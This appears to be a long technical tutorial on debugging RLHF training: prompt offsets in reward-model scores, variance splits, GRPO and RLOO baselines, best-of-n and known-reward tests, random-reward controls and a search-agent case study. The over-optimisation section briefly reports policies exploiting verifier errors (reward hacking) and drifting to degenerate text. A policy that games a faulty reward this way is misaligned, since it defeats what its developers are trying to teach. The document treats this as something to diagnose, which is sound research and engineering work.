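A reward model can rank the summaries of every post correctly and still give scores that depend mostly on the post. If all summaries of one post score around 4 and all summaries of another score around −2, the policy can do little about most of the variation in reward, because it doesn't choose its prompts. The last item in Hugging Face's debugging list warns about this and suggests subtracting the score of the prompt alone from the score of the prompt and completion together. That remedy is doubtful for most reward models, for reasons that become clearer once the score is split into two parts:

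$$r(x,y) = b(x) + d(x,y)$$

Here b(x), the prompt offset, is the average score of the policy's completions to prompt x, and d(x,y) is how far the score of completion y is above or below that average. Only d contains information about which completions are better.

### Why training the reward model doesn't remove the offset

The pairwise loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt:

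$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = [b(x)+d(x,y_w)] - [b(x)+d(x,y_l)] = d(x,y_w) - d(x,y_l)$$

Adding 100 to every score for one prompt would change neither the loss nor the held-out accuracy, because the offset cancels whatever its value. More preference data therefore can't correct an offset, and an accuracy test can't detect one. Statisticians call such a quantity non-identifiable because the data cannot determine it.

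*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023), the paper that introduced DPO, calls two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by an offset $b(x)$ that depends on the prompt $x$ alone. It proves that equivalent reward functions imply the same preferences and have the same best policy under a KL penalty. The second result follows from the formula given earlier for that policy. The offset multiplies the probability of every completion to a prompt by the same factor, $e^{b(x)/\beta}$, which cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. In the earlier example, raising the scores of cheerful, neutral and explicit text by 10 points each would still give 76% cheerful text.

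So an offset doesn't change what the policy should learn. It still causes trouble because a real run estimates the right direction from a limited number of samples, and some steps in the code compare scores across prompts.

Shifting the scores so that human-written summaries average zero, as OpenAI does, doesn't help, because it moves every prompt's scores by the same amount. Rafailov and colleagues mention a stricter normalisation in earlier work, which sets the average to zero for *each* prompt. Training on ratings instead of comparisons also constrains the offset. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) shows that a reward model trained to reproduce ratings is penalised when a prompt's average score differs from its average rating.

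### Measuring how much of the reward comes from the prompt

To measure the offset, an engineer can sample several completions for each of many prompts, score them and split the variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_x[b(x)]}_{\text{between prompts}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_y(d(x,y))\big]}_{\text{within prompts}}$$

Suppose the policy writes four summaries of the post about the loud television and four of the post about the girlfriend and the friend.

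| | Television post | Girlfriend post |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 4.0, 4.2, 3.8, 4.0 | −2.0, −1.6, −2.4, −2.0 |
| Average | 4.0 | −2.0 |
| Variance within the prompt | 0.02 | 0.08 |

The within-prompt variance averages 0.05. The two prompt averages each lie 3 points from the overall mean of 1.0, so the between-prompt variance is 9. Within-prompt variance is therefore 0.05 of the total 9.05, or about 0.6%.

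If the trainer uses the batch mean as its baseline, the worst television summary has an advantage of +2.8 and the best girlfriend summary has −2.6. The update then makes the bad summary more likely and the good one less likely. With enough samples these errors cancel, because the probabilities of all possible television summaries have to add up to 1 and can't all rise. But the noise in the gradient grows roughly with the average squared advantage, which is 9.05 here and would be 0.05 if the trainer subtracted each prompt's own average. Using the batch mean would therefore take around 180 times as many completions for the same precision.

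With few completions per prompt, the simple calculation overstates the offset. Even if b(x) were the same for every prompt, the averages of four completions would differ by chance and seem to account for about 25% of the variance. The correction divides by n − 1 when calculating each prompt's variance, then subtracts 1/n of the average within-prompt variance from the variance of the prompt averages. The result can be slightly negative when there is no offset.

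Some variance between prompts is normal. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured six reward models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2, a set of rated responses. Differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variance in the models' scores, but roughly none of the variance in human ratings of the same responses. Three of the six models were trained on ratings, which evidently didn't remove the effect. On an older dataset, HelpSteer, the share for human ratings was 26%, so people sometimes rate the answers to one prompt higher than those to another. A share of 50% is therefore unremarkable, but the 99.4% in the example would be extreme. Samples from a single policy may resemble each other more than the responses in these datasets do, which would raise the share.

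The problem can be hard to see in standard logs. According to Hugging Face, TRL calculates its logged reward standard deviation over the full batch. In the example this would be 3.0, which suggests plenty of signal, even though the typical spread among summaries of one post is 0.22. TRL also logs the share of samples whose group has no spread, but that would be zero here. The within-prompt standard deviation is therefore worth logging separately.

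Prompt offsets also add noise to the mean reward. If the offsets have a standard deviation of 3 and each batch contains eight prompts, the choice of prompts alone moves the batch mean by about 1.1 points, which would hide a real improvement of 0.2 for a long time. Comparing two checkpoints on the same prompts cancels the offsets.

Offsets also interfere with rules that treat all prompts alike. For example, a fixed score of −1 for a missing end token would penalize omitting it on the television post and reward omitting it on the girlfriend post. Clipping rewards to between −1 and 1 would give every television summary 1 and every girlfriend summary −1, so a trainer that must clip should subtract the prompt's average first.

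### A reward model that ignores the prompt

A reward model can also have the opposite fault and ignore the prompt when scoring completions. The variance split doesn't detect this. Completions to different prompts differ in length, style and subject, so their average scores would differ even if the reward model wasn't given the prompt. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every prompt with one fixed instruction, 44% to 59% of the variance still lay between the original prompts. Much of the prompt's apparent effect on the score therefore comes from differences between the completions.

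An engineer can test for this fault by scoring each response under its own prompt and under several prompts it doesn't answer. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used four random wrong prompts per response, so a reward model that ignored the prompt would give its highest score under the right prompt about 20% of the time.

| Reward model | Variance between prompts | The same, with one fixed instruction | Drop under a wrong prompt, in standard deviations | Own prompt scores highest |
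|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 51% | 59% | 3.65 | 99% |
| Skywork-Reward (Llama 3.1) | 45% | 44% | 3.60 | 98% |
| DPA | 57% | 48% | 3.37 | 94% |
| URM | 34% | 59% | 3.25 | 99% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3) | 53% | 52% | 3.16 | 99% |
| Tulu 3 | 64% | 55% | 1.09 | 88% |

All six models clearly use the prompt, though Tulu 3 uses it much less than the others. Random prompts make the test easy because almost nothing in the completion fits them. The reward dropped less with prompts on a related task, by 1.08 to 2.55 standard deviations.

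A missing end token can make a working reward model fail this check. Five of the six models use one, and removing it cut the drop by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations in four of them. A small drop is therefore a reason to check the formatting before concluding that the reward model is faulty.

Prompt offsets can also distort the test when it covers only a few completions. Suppose a reward model adds an offset for the post to a score for the writing, and never checks whether the two belong together:

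| | Television summary | Girlfriend summary |
|---|---|---|
| Scored under the television post | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Scored under the girlfriend post | −2.0 | −3.0 |

The television summary loses 6 points under the wrong post, which looks like a strong sense of relevance. But the girlfriend summary *gains* 6 points under the wrong post. Taking the difference of the differences removes both the offset and the general quality of the writing:

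$$I = [r(x_1,y_1) - r(x_1,y_2)] - [r(x_2,y_1) - r(x_2,y_2)]$$

Here I = (4.0 − 3.0) − (−2.0 + 3.0) = 0, so the reward model doesn't reward a match between post and summary. A useful reward model should give clearly positive values of I for most pairs of prompts.

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain how this fault can arise in training. Most preference pairs contain two responses that appear nowhere else in the dataset, so a reward model can lower its loss by learning which response looks better, without using the prompt. They tested QRM-Llama3-8B, an open reward model, on two of its training datasets with the prompts replaced by random ones. The reward gaps between preferred and rejected responses stayed centred on their original values.

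That result may look worse than it is, because under a random prompt both responses are off topic, and the better-written one may still deserve the higher score. A reward model could lower both scores by 3 points, as the models in the table do, and leave the gap between them unchanged.

Another experiment by Mao and colleagues is more convincing because the prompt *reverses* the right answer. For half of a preference dataset, they added a copy of each comparison with the labels swapped and a new instruction in the prompt. The instruction was to make the response "as short as possible" if the preferred response had been the longer one, and as long as possible otherwise. A reward model that used the prompt could learn both versions, but average accuracy on the first RewardBench fell from 52.0% to 46.4% because the model mostly learned the simple rule about length. A finished reward model can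 be tested quickly in the same way, since adding a request for brevity to the prompt should raise the short answer's score relative to the long one's.

Their remedy estimates how much of each gap is "prompt-free", meaning that it depends only on the two responses. This part, Δ, is the value that solves

$$\mathbb{E}_{x'}\Big[\sigma\big(r(x',y_1) - r(x',y_2) - \Delta\big)\Big] = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

where the average runs over other prompts, weighted by how likely each is to have produced the two responses. Training then gives priority to comparisons with a small Δ, since those with a large one mostly reinforce an existing bias. This brought accuracy in the length experiment back to 51.6%. With an ordinary preference dataset, it raised the accuracy of an eight-billion-parameter reward model from 72% to 82%. Policies trained by DPO on the improved model's choices also did better, but Mao and colleagues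 didn't test online reinforcement learning. They acknowledge that a score may not split neatly into a sum of two parts, and for that reason don't use the prompt-related part directly as the reward.

Swapping the prompt is a better test than deleting it. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, a 2025 paper on mathematical reasoning, found that removing the question only slightly reduced a reward model's ability to pick the best solution from several, while shuffling the questions reduced it the most. A worked solution usually restates much of the problem, so a reward model can work without the question and still detect a mismatched one.

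### Ways to remove the offset

The table compares several baselines on the worst television summary, which should have a negative advantage, and the best girlfriend summary, which should have a positive one.

| Baseline | Worst television summary (3.8) | Best girlfriend summary (−1.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Batch mean of 1.0 | +2.8 | −2.6 |
| Reference answers that score 4.3 and −1.9, then the batch mean | −0.3 | +0.5 |
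| Value function that predicts 3.5 and −1.0 | +0.3 | −0.6 |
| Average of the other three summaries (RLOO) | −0.27 | +0.53 |
| Group mean | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| Group mean, then division by the standard deviation (GRPO) | −1.41 | +1.41 |

The table leaves out Hugging Face's suggestion, the score of the prompt alone, because pairwise training only makes the score at a completion's end token meaningful, and a bare prompt has no completion. Adding a neutral reply and an end token doesn't seem to work either. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski scored "Thank you for your question. I will do my best to help." after every prompt. Across prompts, the correlation between this score and the average score of the real responses ranged from −0.30 to 0.40 in the six models. If the neutral reply's scores vary as much between prompts as the averages do, subtracting them reduces the between-prompt variance only when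 the correlation exceeds 0.5. At a correlation of 0.40, subtracting them would increase that variance by about 20%.

The suggestion makes more sense for a reward model whose scores at earlier tokens are also trained. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes one. When it scores "It is Rome" as the answer to a question about Italy's capital, the score dips during the filler words and rises sharply at "Rome". If a score partway through predicts the final one, the score at the end of the prompt should be close to b(x).

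Subtracting the score of a reference answer, such as the human-written summary, avoids the problem because the reference has an end token. The offset cancels exactly, though the reference's own quality still shifts the scores of all completions to that prompt by the same amount. In the example, the between-prompt variance falls from 9 to 0.01. This method needs a reference for every prompt, and one badly misjudged reference shifts the scores of a whole group, so averaging the scores of several references is safer.

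Subtracting a reference score can make the selection worse when a reward model is used to choose training data from many prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski kept the 30% of responses with the highest scores. With raw scores, the selected responses had an average helpfulness of 3.20 to 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.83 for a random choice. Subtracting the average score of twelve reference responses to each prompt lowered the results by 0.07 to 0.33 points, because the offsets partly reflected which prompts had good responses. This doesn't count against removing the offsets in reinforcement learning, where the comparison that matters is between completions to the same prompt. In a preliminary test, models trained on the two selections also performed about equally well.

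PPO's value function can learn the offset, but until its predictions are good, advantages can have the wrong sign. The value function in the table correctly predicts higher scores for television summaries than for girlfriend summaries, but its predictions are off by 0.5 and 1.0 points, more than the differences between summaries of the same post. Offsets seem fairly hard to predict for new prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's linear predictor, based on a numerical representation of the prompt, explained only 7% to 31% of the variance in average scores. A full value network should do better, and AgileRL's probe with a reward that depends only on the prompt directly tests whether it can.

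The per-prompt averages in RLOO and GRPO need no prediction and remove an offset of any size, but they require sampling several completions for each prompt. In this example, RLOO's advantages are a third larger than those from the plain group mean because RLOO leaves each completion's own reward out of the average it is compared with.

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) objects to using group averages as baselines when rewards are 0 or 1. Only groups with mixed rewards change the policy, and these groups aren't representative. If the policy solves a problem 5% of the time, groups of eight that contain a success have an average reward of about 15%. The baseline in those groups is too high, so correct answers to hard problems get smaller advantages than they should. But averaged over all groups, including those that contribute nothing, the expected update still points in the right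 direction after the group mean is subtracted. The bias affects how strongly the policy learns from each hard problem, which is much less serious than an advantage with the wrong sign.

### Reward variance and learning speed

Once the offset is gone, the policy can learn only from the within-prompt differences, which may be very small. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that small differences slow learning down even if the reward model ranks every completion correctly. The time T needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount satisfies

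$$T \;\ge\; c\cdot\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}\,r(x,y)\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

where the variance is the within-prompt variance for the starting policy, and c depends on the KL coefficient, the maximum length and the model. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time rises tenfold. The reason is that the gradient shrinks when the completions the policy is likely to write all get similar rewards, and the proof shows that it can't quickly grow again. The theorem assumes exact gradients and extremely small steps, so it describes a tendency and can't predict the length of a real run.

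Razin and colleagues then tested the idea on a 2.8-billion-parameter model. They used ArmoRM as a stand-in for people's true preferences and trained five reward models on its labels. They also built a reward model that ranked everything exactly as ArmoRM did but squeezed the scores closer together. After all the reward models were scaled to a comparable range, the squeezed one had a within-prompt variance of 0.11. The best of the five trained models had a variance of 0.63 but ranked only 66% of the policy's own completions correctly. RLOO training with the squeezed model raised the true reward more slowly than training with the less accurate ones. During the first couple of epochs, training with an imperfect reward model also raised the true reward more than training on ArmoRM's own scores.

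After one epoch, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward, while accuracy on the policy's own completions correlated at −0.28. The negative correlation may not hold in general, because it comes from a handful of reward models, including the deliberately squeezed one. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

High variance alone isn't enough. In a later experiment, the public reward model RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it produced the largest rise in its own reward, but its rankings were poor and the true reward didn't rise to match. Inaccurate reward models are also more likely to lead to over-optimisation in longer runs.

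The reward variance within a prompt depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so it must be measured on samples from the policy that will be trained. If the variance is low, either the policy is probably writing nearly identical completions or the reward model is probably giving similar scores to completions that differ in quality. The earlier test with small errors in the policy's own completions helps tell these apart. If the reward model passes that test, the policy needs to produce more varied samples.

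### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation seems to be a simple fix for low variance. In the remedies table, it changes the advantages of −0.2 and +0.4 to −1.41 and +1.41, making them the same size even though the girlfriend summaries differ twice as much as the television summaries.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation would help with Razin and colleagues' squeezed reward model, because its small differences were all correct, but it also enlarges noise. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems, proves that the squared advantages add up to the same total in every group with unequal rewards. If seven of eight completions have the same reward and the eighth is higher by a tiny amount, the eighth gets an advantage of 2.47 and the others get −0.35, the same as if one answer had been right and seven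 wrong. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two completions, the division preserves only which one scored higher.

The best-known objection concerns verifiers. Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right", drops the division because it gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) works out the effect for very large groups. Without the division, training maximises the average success rate p. With it, training maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, and the weight on a small improvement becomes

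$$w(p) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

An improvement of one percentage point then counts about five times as much on a problem the policy solves 1% of the time as on one it solves half the time. Someone who cares about hard problems might want this weighting, so it is as much a choice of objective as a mistake.

In groups of ordinary size, the effect is much smaller. With eight completions and rewards of 0 or 1, the standard deviation of a mixed group lies between 0.35 and 0.53, so the division changes the relative weight of two groups by a factor of at most 1.5. Verma exaggerates in describing the formula as shouting about nearly unanimous groups and almost whispering about evenly split ones. The average absolute advantage is 0.62 in a group split seven to one and 0.94 in a group split four to four, compared with 0.22 and 0.50 without the division. Evenly split groups have larger average advantages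 either way, and the division only narrows the relative gap.

Reward models have no such limit, because their scores can differ by any amount. Suppose the summaries of one post differ in quality and their scores have a standard deviation of 1, while the summaries of another are equally good and their scores differ only through noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Dividing by each group's standard deviation raises the noisy group's squared advantages from 1% of the other group's to the same size. Whether to divide therefore matters more for RLHF than for the maths tasks where most of the dispute has taken place.

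Hugging Face notes that without the division, the size of the updates depends on the scale of the rewards and the mix of prompts in the batch. Adam compensates for much of a constant change in reward scale, but the change still shifts the balance between the reward and any KL penalty, so replacing the reward model may require retuning β.

TRL also offers a compromise that subtracts each group's mean but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which keeps the advantages in noisy groups small. The result depends on whether the code calculates that standard deviation before or after subtracting the group means. In the example, the standard deviation of the raw scores is 3.0, which shrinks the advantages of −0.2 and +0.4 to −0.07 and +0.13. The offset that the group means had removed therefore affects the update again. If the code subtracts the group means first, the standard deviation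 is 0.22 and the advantages become −0.9 and +1.8.

The choice depends on whether small differences in score are real, which an engineer can test by rewording the prompt. Rewording shouldn't change which completion is better. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that rewording accounted for only about 1% to 5% of the total variance in scores, but even 1% of the example's total variance of 9.05 is 0.09, more than the entire within-prompt variance of 0.05. Some of that would shift the scores of all completions to a prompt together and do no harm, so the engineer can check whether the completions stay in the same order. If the best and worst of eight summaries keep their places under three or four rewordings, dividing by the group's standard deviation is probably safe, but if they often trade places, dividing mostly amplifies noise.

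## Separating a faulty reward from faulty optimisation

Suppose a reward model has passed every test so far, but training has not improved the policy. The reward may be wrong in a way nobody thought to test, or the optimiser may be failing to follow a good reward. An engineer can tell these apart by replacing one and keeping the other. They can use the same optimiser to train on a reward known to be right, or use the same reward to pick the best of several completions, without training.

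### Training on a known reward

Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI ran the first kind of test in 2019. They trained a small classifier to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones, then trained a policy to continue passages from books, using the classifier's log-odds that the text was positive as the reward. The classifier defined what counted as good, so its score couldn't be wrong. If the policy had failed to raise the score, the optimiser or the code around it would have been at fault.

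A known reward also makes it possible to estimate how high the reward curve should go. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each completion's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, as described earlier, so its average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[r\,e^{r/\beta}\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}$$

and samples from the reference model are enough to estimate it. Suppose 10% of the reference model's completions score 1, the rest score 0, and β is 0.5. The best possible average is then 0.45. A curve that levels off at 0.44 looks like a failure, but it is almost the most that this β allows.

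After two million continuations, OpenAI's policies were still well below the estimated optimum, and more training closed most of the gap. A run that falls short may therefore only need more steps. The estimate of the optimum stops working at large KL, because the reference model almost never produces the completions that the best policy would produce.

Ziegler and colleagues used the same classifier to test how they trained reward models. A simulated labeller always chose the continuation that the classifier scored higher. They trained a reward model on these choices, trained a policy on the reward model, and scored the policy's output with the classifier. With 20,000 to 60,000 choices, the policy did nearly as well as one trained on the classifier directly. If direct training works and this version doesn't, either the fault is in how the reward model learns from the choices, or there are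 too few choices.

A policy's success on a known reward is not evidence that the reward is a good one. People preferred continuations from a policy trained on human feedback to those from a policy trained on the classifier in 77% of comparisons.

The substitute reward should test the optimiser under the same conditions as the real one. If the real task has completions of 1,000 tokens and a reward that is usually 0, a policy that learns to write cheerful sentences of 24 tokens has passed a much easier test. For long completions, one option is to reward closeness to a target length, such as 300 words. The correct behaviour is obvious, and completions of different lengths test how the code handles padding and the end token.

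A failure narrows the search to the optimiser and the code around it, but the cause may not be a bug. Lambert notes in *RL Implementation & Practice* that PPO often stops improving because its loss estimates are too noisy, and only more samples fix this. PPO's value function may also be at fault. To check it, WalkingLabs suggests training only the value function on a single fixed batch of completions. If it can't learn to predict the rewards in that batch, the advantages computed from it are mostly noise.

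### Selecting completions instead of training

The second test applies best-of-n sampling to the starting policy. An engineer might generate 16 completions for each of 300 prompts and pair the highest-scoring one with another drawn at random from the remaining 15. People, or a judge that was not used in the reward, then choose the better completion in each pair without knowing which one scored highest.

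If the reward were useless, judges would prefer the winners about half the time, give or take 6 percentage points. A result of 62% would be good evidence that the reward selects better text, and a result well below 50% would suggest a reversed sign. A result near 50% is harder to interpret, because the judges may be unable to tell good completions from bad ones. Adding a few pairs in which one completion contains a deliberate error helps to check whether they can. A judge model that shares the reward model's bias towards long answers would repeat its mistakes, so the two should have different training data and preferably different base models.

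Selection moves the output distribution only a short way from the starting policy. To see how far, let u be the share of the policy's completions that score lower than a given completion. For a random completion, every value of u between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For the best of n, the density of u is $n\,u^{n-1}$, and the average of log u is −1/n. The KL divergence is therefore

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

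For n = 16 this is 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84 nats, the unit of KL when the logarithms are natural. The formula assumes no two completions get the same score. Ties make the true value smaller, so the formula gives an upper bound. With a verifier that returns 0 or 1 and a policy that is right half the time, the best of 16 is a random correct answer, and the KL is only about 0.69 nats.

The bound grows slowly with n. In its 2019 runs, OpenAI aimed for a KL of 6 nats for descriptive text and 10 for cheerful text. Best-of-n would need about 1,100 completions per prompt to reach 6 nats and about 60,000 to reach 10. The policies that learned to run words together had reached a KL of 50 and 85 nats.

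A pass at 1.84 nats doesn't show that the reward is sound for a policy that drifts further. The density $n\,u^{n-1}$ never exceeds n, so best-of-16 can make a completion at most 16 times as likely as before. If the starting policy uses a trick once in a million completions, at most 16 in a million selected completions will contain it, and someone who judges 300 pairs is unlikely to see it. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update builds on the last.

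A pass therefore shows that the reward can identify the better samples among those the policy *already* writes. Repeating the test with samples from later checkpoints shows whether this still holds for the text the policy writes at that point in the run. If the winners beat random samples at the start but not at step 500, the reward stopped being useful somewhere in between.

### The four outcomes

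| Known reward, usual optimiser | Real reward, best-of-n | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Policy learns | Winners are better | Each part works alone. The policy may drift to text that the reward misjudges, or the reward may give too weak a signal |
| Policy learns | Winners are no better | The reward is at fault |
| Policy doesn't learn | Winners are better | The optimiser, its settings or its code is at fault |
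| Policy doesn't learn | Winners are no better | Both are at fault, or something they share, such as the prompt template or truncation |

Best-of-n is a sensible first test because it takes only generation and some judging. If the samples with the highest reward are no better than random ones, adjusting the learning rate is unlikely to help.

Both tests need a reward that stays fixed. OpenAI's summarisation system collected labels, retrained the reward model and trained the policy all at the same time, and Ziegler and colleagues could often debug it only by switching to a fixed dataset. They recommend collecting labels in batches instead, then training the reward model and freezing it before training the policy.

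In the first row, the cause may also lie outside the reward and the optimiser. Verma spent some time blaming a model for failing questions that required several searches, but the software had been cutting the model off after too few turns. Raising the limit to four turns increased accuracy on those questions by about 15 percentage points.

### When each part works alone

The drift problem in the first row is over-optimisation. The standard early study of it is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Asking people to judge thousands of policies would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on comparisons labelled by the gold model, optimised policies against the smaller models, and then used the gold model to check whether the policies had really improved.

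With best-of-n, the gold score closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where a and b depend on the reward model. With reinforcement learning, log d replaced the second d. In both cases the gold score first rises and then falls, while the score from the smaller model keeps rising.

Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.2. The gold score is 0.99 at a KL of 1.84 nats, the value for best-of-16. It peaks at 1.25 when the KL reaches 6.25 nats, drops to 0.80 at 16, and returns to zero at 25. An engineer who tested only best-of-16 would see the improvement but not the decline. These numbers don't apply directly to reinforcement learning, because Gao and colleagues found that it used much more KL than best-of-n selection for the same improvement.

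In these experiments, larger reward models and more preference data raised the peak gold score. A KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at a given KL, and had much the same effect as stopping training early. Another remedy is to retrain the reward model on the policy's newer outputs. In OpenAI's work on Reddit summaries, labellers preferred a policy trained this way to one trained with a fixed reward model (71% of the time according to the paper's introduction, 64% according to its results table). Retraining made no difference for cheerful and descriptive text.

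Over-optimisation can also happen without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found a similar decline with DPO and related methods, sometimes before the end of the first pass through the data.

Whether a faulty reward gets exploited also depends on the policy. In their survey of RLVR, Gupta and Joshi conclude that a policy can exploit an error in the verifier only if it can already produce the text that triggers the error. Llama-3.1-8B resisted reward hacking even after researchers had primed it, while Qwen models of similar size did not. A reward that seems safe with one model may therefore fail with another, and a small development model may be too weak to find the flaw.

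### Training on random rewards

So far, a rise in the held-out score, meaning the score on problems not used in training, has counted as evidence that the reward works. *Spurious Rewards*, by Shao and colleagues (2025), showed that this inference can be wrong. The researchers trained models on maths problems in the usual way but replaced the reward. One version rewarded answers at random, another rewarded only their format, and another rewarded incorrect answers.

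Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models trained with random rewards improved little or got worse. If a bug made a verifier return random scores, a developer training this Qwen model would see a gain of about 21 points and probably conclude that the verifier was working.

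The result is strange because random rewards should cancel out. The advantage doesn't depend on the completion, so an update is as likely to raise a completion's probability as to lower it, and the expected update is zero. Gupta and Joshi describe three competing explanations.

Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to clipping, which limits the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. If the old probability is 0.85, the ratio can't exceed 1/0.85, or about 1.18, so the upper limit of 1.2 never blocks an increase. The lower limit of 0.8 does block some decreases. The random increases and decreases then no longer cancel out, and the policy drifts towards what it already favours. For Qwen, that included reasoning in the style of computer code, which happened to work well on these problems. This explanation applies only with several updates per batch, since nothing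 gets clipped with only one.

Another explanation is contamination, meaning that the benchmark's problems were in the model's training data. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) develops this idea, arguing that the training makes Qwen models retrieve stored answers. The third explanation is that the gains come from the strength of the starting model, and that the bias from clipping is too small to matter. The evidence offered for it is that models outside the Qwen family also gained.

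The baseline is also in dispute. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out that some experiments left out the usual instruction to put the final answer in a box, and that Qwen-Math's starting score depends heavily on such prompt details. As with the mismatched templates described earlier, part of the gain may just be recovery from an unfamiliar prompt.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows how much the outcome can depend on the setup. Two versions of a model changed by different amounts when trained on the same completions and the same random rewards. In another experiment, which used a string of random tokens as input, the results differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a maths problem.

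The disagreement is unresolved, but the control is useful whatever the explanation. An engineer can repeat a run with the same model, prompts and settings but a random reward, then compare the two held-out scores. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, the difference was 7.7 points, a better measure of what the correct answers contributed than the full 29.1-point gain. If the two runs improve equally, the experiment can't show that the reward works, and it needs a different model or a newer benchmark, such as AIME 2025, where the gains from random rewards largely vanished.

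### Reading the curves together

Substitution tests take time and are not always worth running. A single curve rarely shows whether a test is worthwhile, but certain combinations of curves point to a likely cause.

| Reward | KL | Length and entropy | Held-out score | First check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Grows slowly | Little change | Rises | Read a few samples and continue |
| Rises | Grows quickly | Length or style shifts | Falls | Read the highest-scoring completions, then run best-of-n from the latest checkpoint |
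| Rises | Grows slowly | Format errors appear only in evaluation | Falls | Compare the exact prompts in training and evaluation |
| Rises | Any | Length keeps climbing | Flat | Compare reward with length within groups, and check how the loss weights tokens |
| Flat | Near zero | Little change | Flat | Check the learning rate and the share of groups with equal rewards |
| Falls after rising | Jumps | Entropy drops to almost zero or shoots up | Falls | Check clipping, gradient size and the generation engine, then train on a known reward |

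The second and third rows show why a rising reward with a falling held-out score doesn't prove the reward is wrong. Verma lists two coding faults that produce this pattern. In one, training and evaluation use different chat templates, so the policy gets better at answering prompts in a format that the evaluation never uses. In the other, the loss for a tool-using agent includes the text its tools return, so the agent learns to recite search results, which is visible in its completions.

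Verma reports that entropy, the spread of rewards and KL usually show signs of trouble 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks. In his runs, the reward also lagged behind the model's real ability by 50 to 100 steps, so a few steps of flat reward are a poor reason to stop a run. He warns that the lags may differ in other setups.

The held-out test needs enough questions to give a precise score. At an accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 16 points with 36 questions and 4.4 points with 500. One of Verma's checkpoints scored 66.7% on the small version of a trivia test and 55.6% on the large one.

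### Published thresholds

Many guides give thresholds for intervening, which are best treated as rules of thumb. They come from experience with particular models, and the same number can mean different things in different code.

Verma suggests a maximum KL of about 0.5, while OpenAI aimed for 6 to 10 and Hugging Face considers 0 to 10 normal. These figures probably differ because Verma's is an average per token and the others are totals per completion. OpenAI's continuations had 24 tokens, so 10 nats is about 0.42 per token, close to Verma's limit. In a completion of 1,000 tokens, 0.5 per token would add up to 500 nats. WalkingLabs avoids the problem by recommending a pause when KL exceeds twice its target, whatever the target is.

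WalkingLabs and *The post-training instrument cluster* treat clipping more than 40% of tokens as too much, and Lambert puts the limit at 50%. *The post-training instrument cluster* also warns that updates may be too cautious if the share is below 1%. But if the trainer makes one update per batch, the share is always zero, so this warning would appear throughout a healthy run.

The same guide recommends an alarm when the standard deviation of the reward drops below 0.05. That threshold might be sensible for rewards between 0 and 1, but dividing every reward by 100 would trigger the alarm without changing GRPO's advantages. The right floor for entropy depends on the task. Verma uses 0.10 per token for about ten steps in a row, but a policy that has to output short, fixed commands will naturally have low entropy. It is safer to record each metric's normal range in a run that worked and look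 for departures from it.

### A search agent with a rising reward

Verma's 2026 book describes in detail the search agent mentioned earlier, whose accuracy fell while its reward looked healthy. The book is one practitioner's report of his own runs and was not peer reviewed. Verma trained a four-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching a fixed collection of documents. The reward was a weighted sum of five parts: how closely the answer overlapped with the correct one, how well the retrieved text supported it, and penalties for extra searches, repeated searches and malformed commands.

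| Step | Training reward | Held-out exact match | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Rising | About 26.8% | Support from retrieved text improving |
| 1,000 | About 0.50 | About 19.9% | Support at about 88%, roughly one search per question |
| 1,302 | Collapses | Poor | Completions grow until the limit cuts them off |
| 1,416, with the length limit doubled | Collapses again | Poor | |

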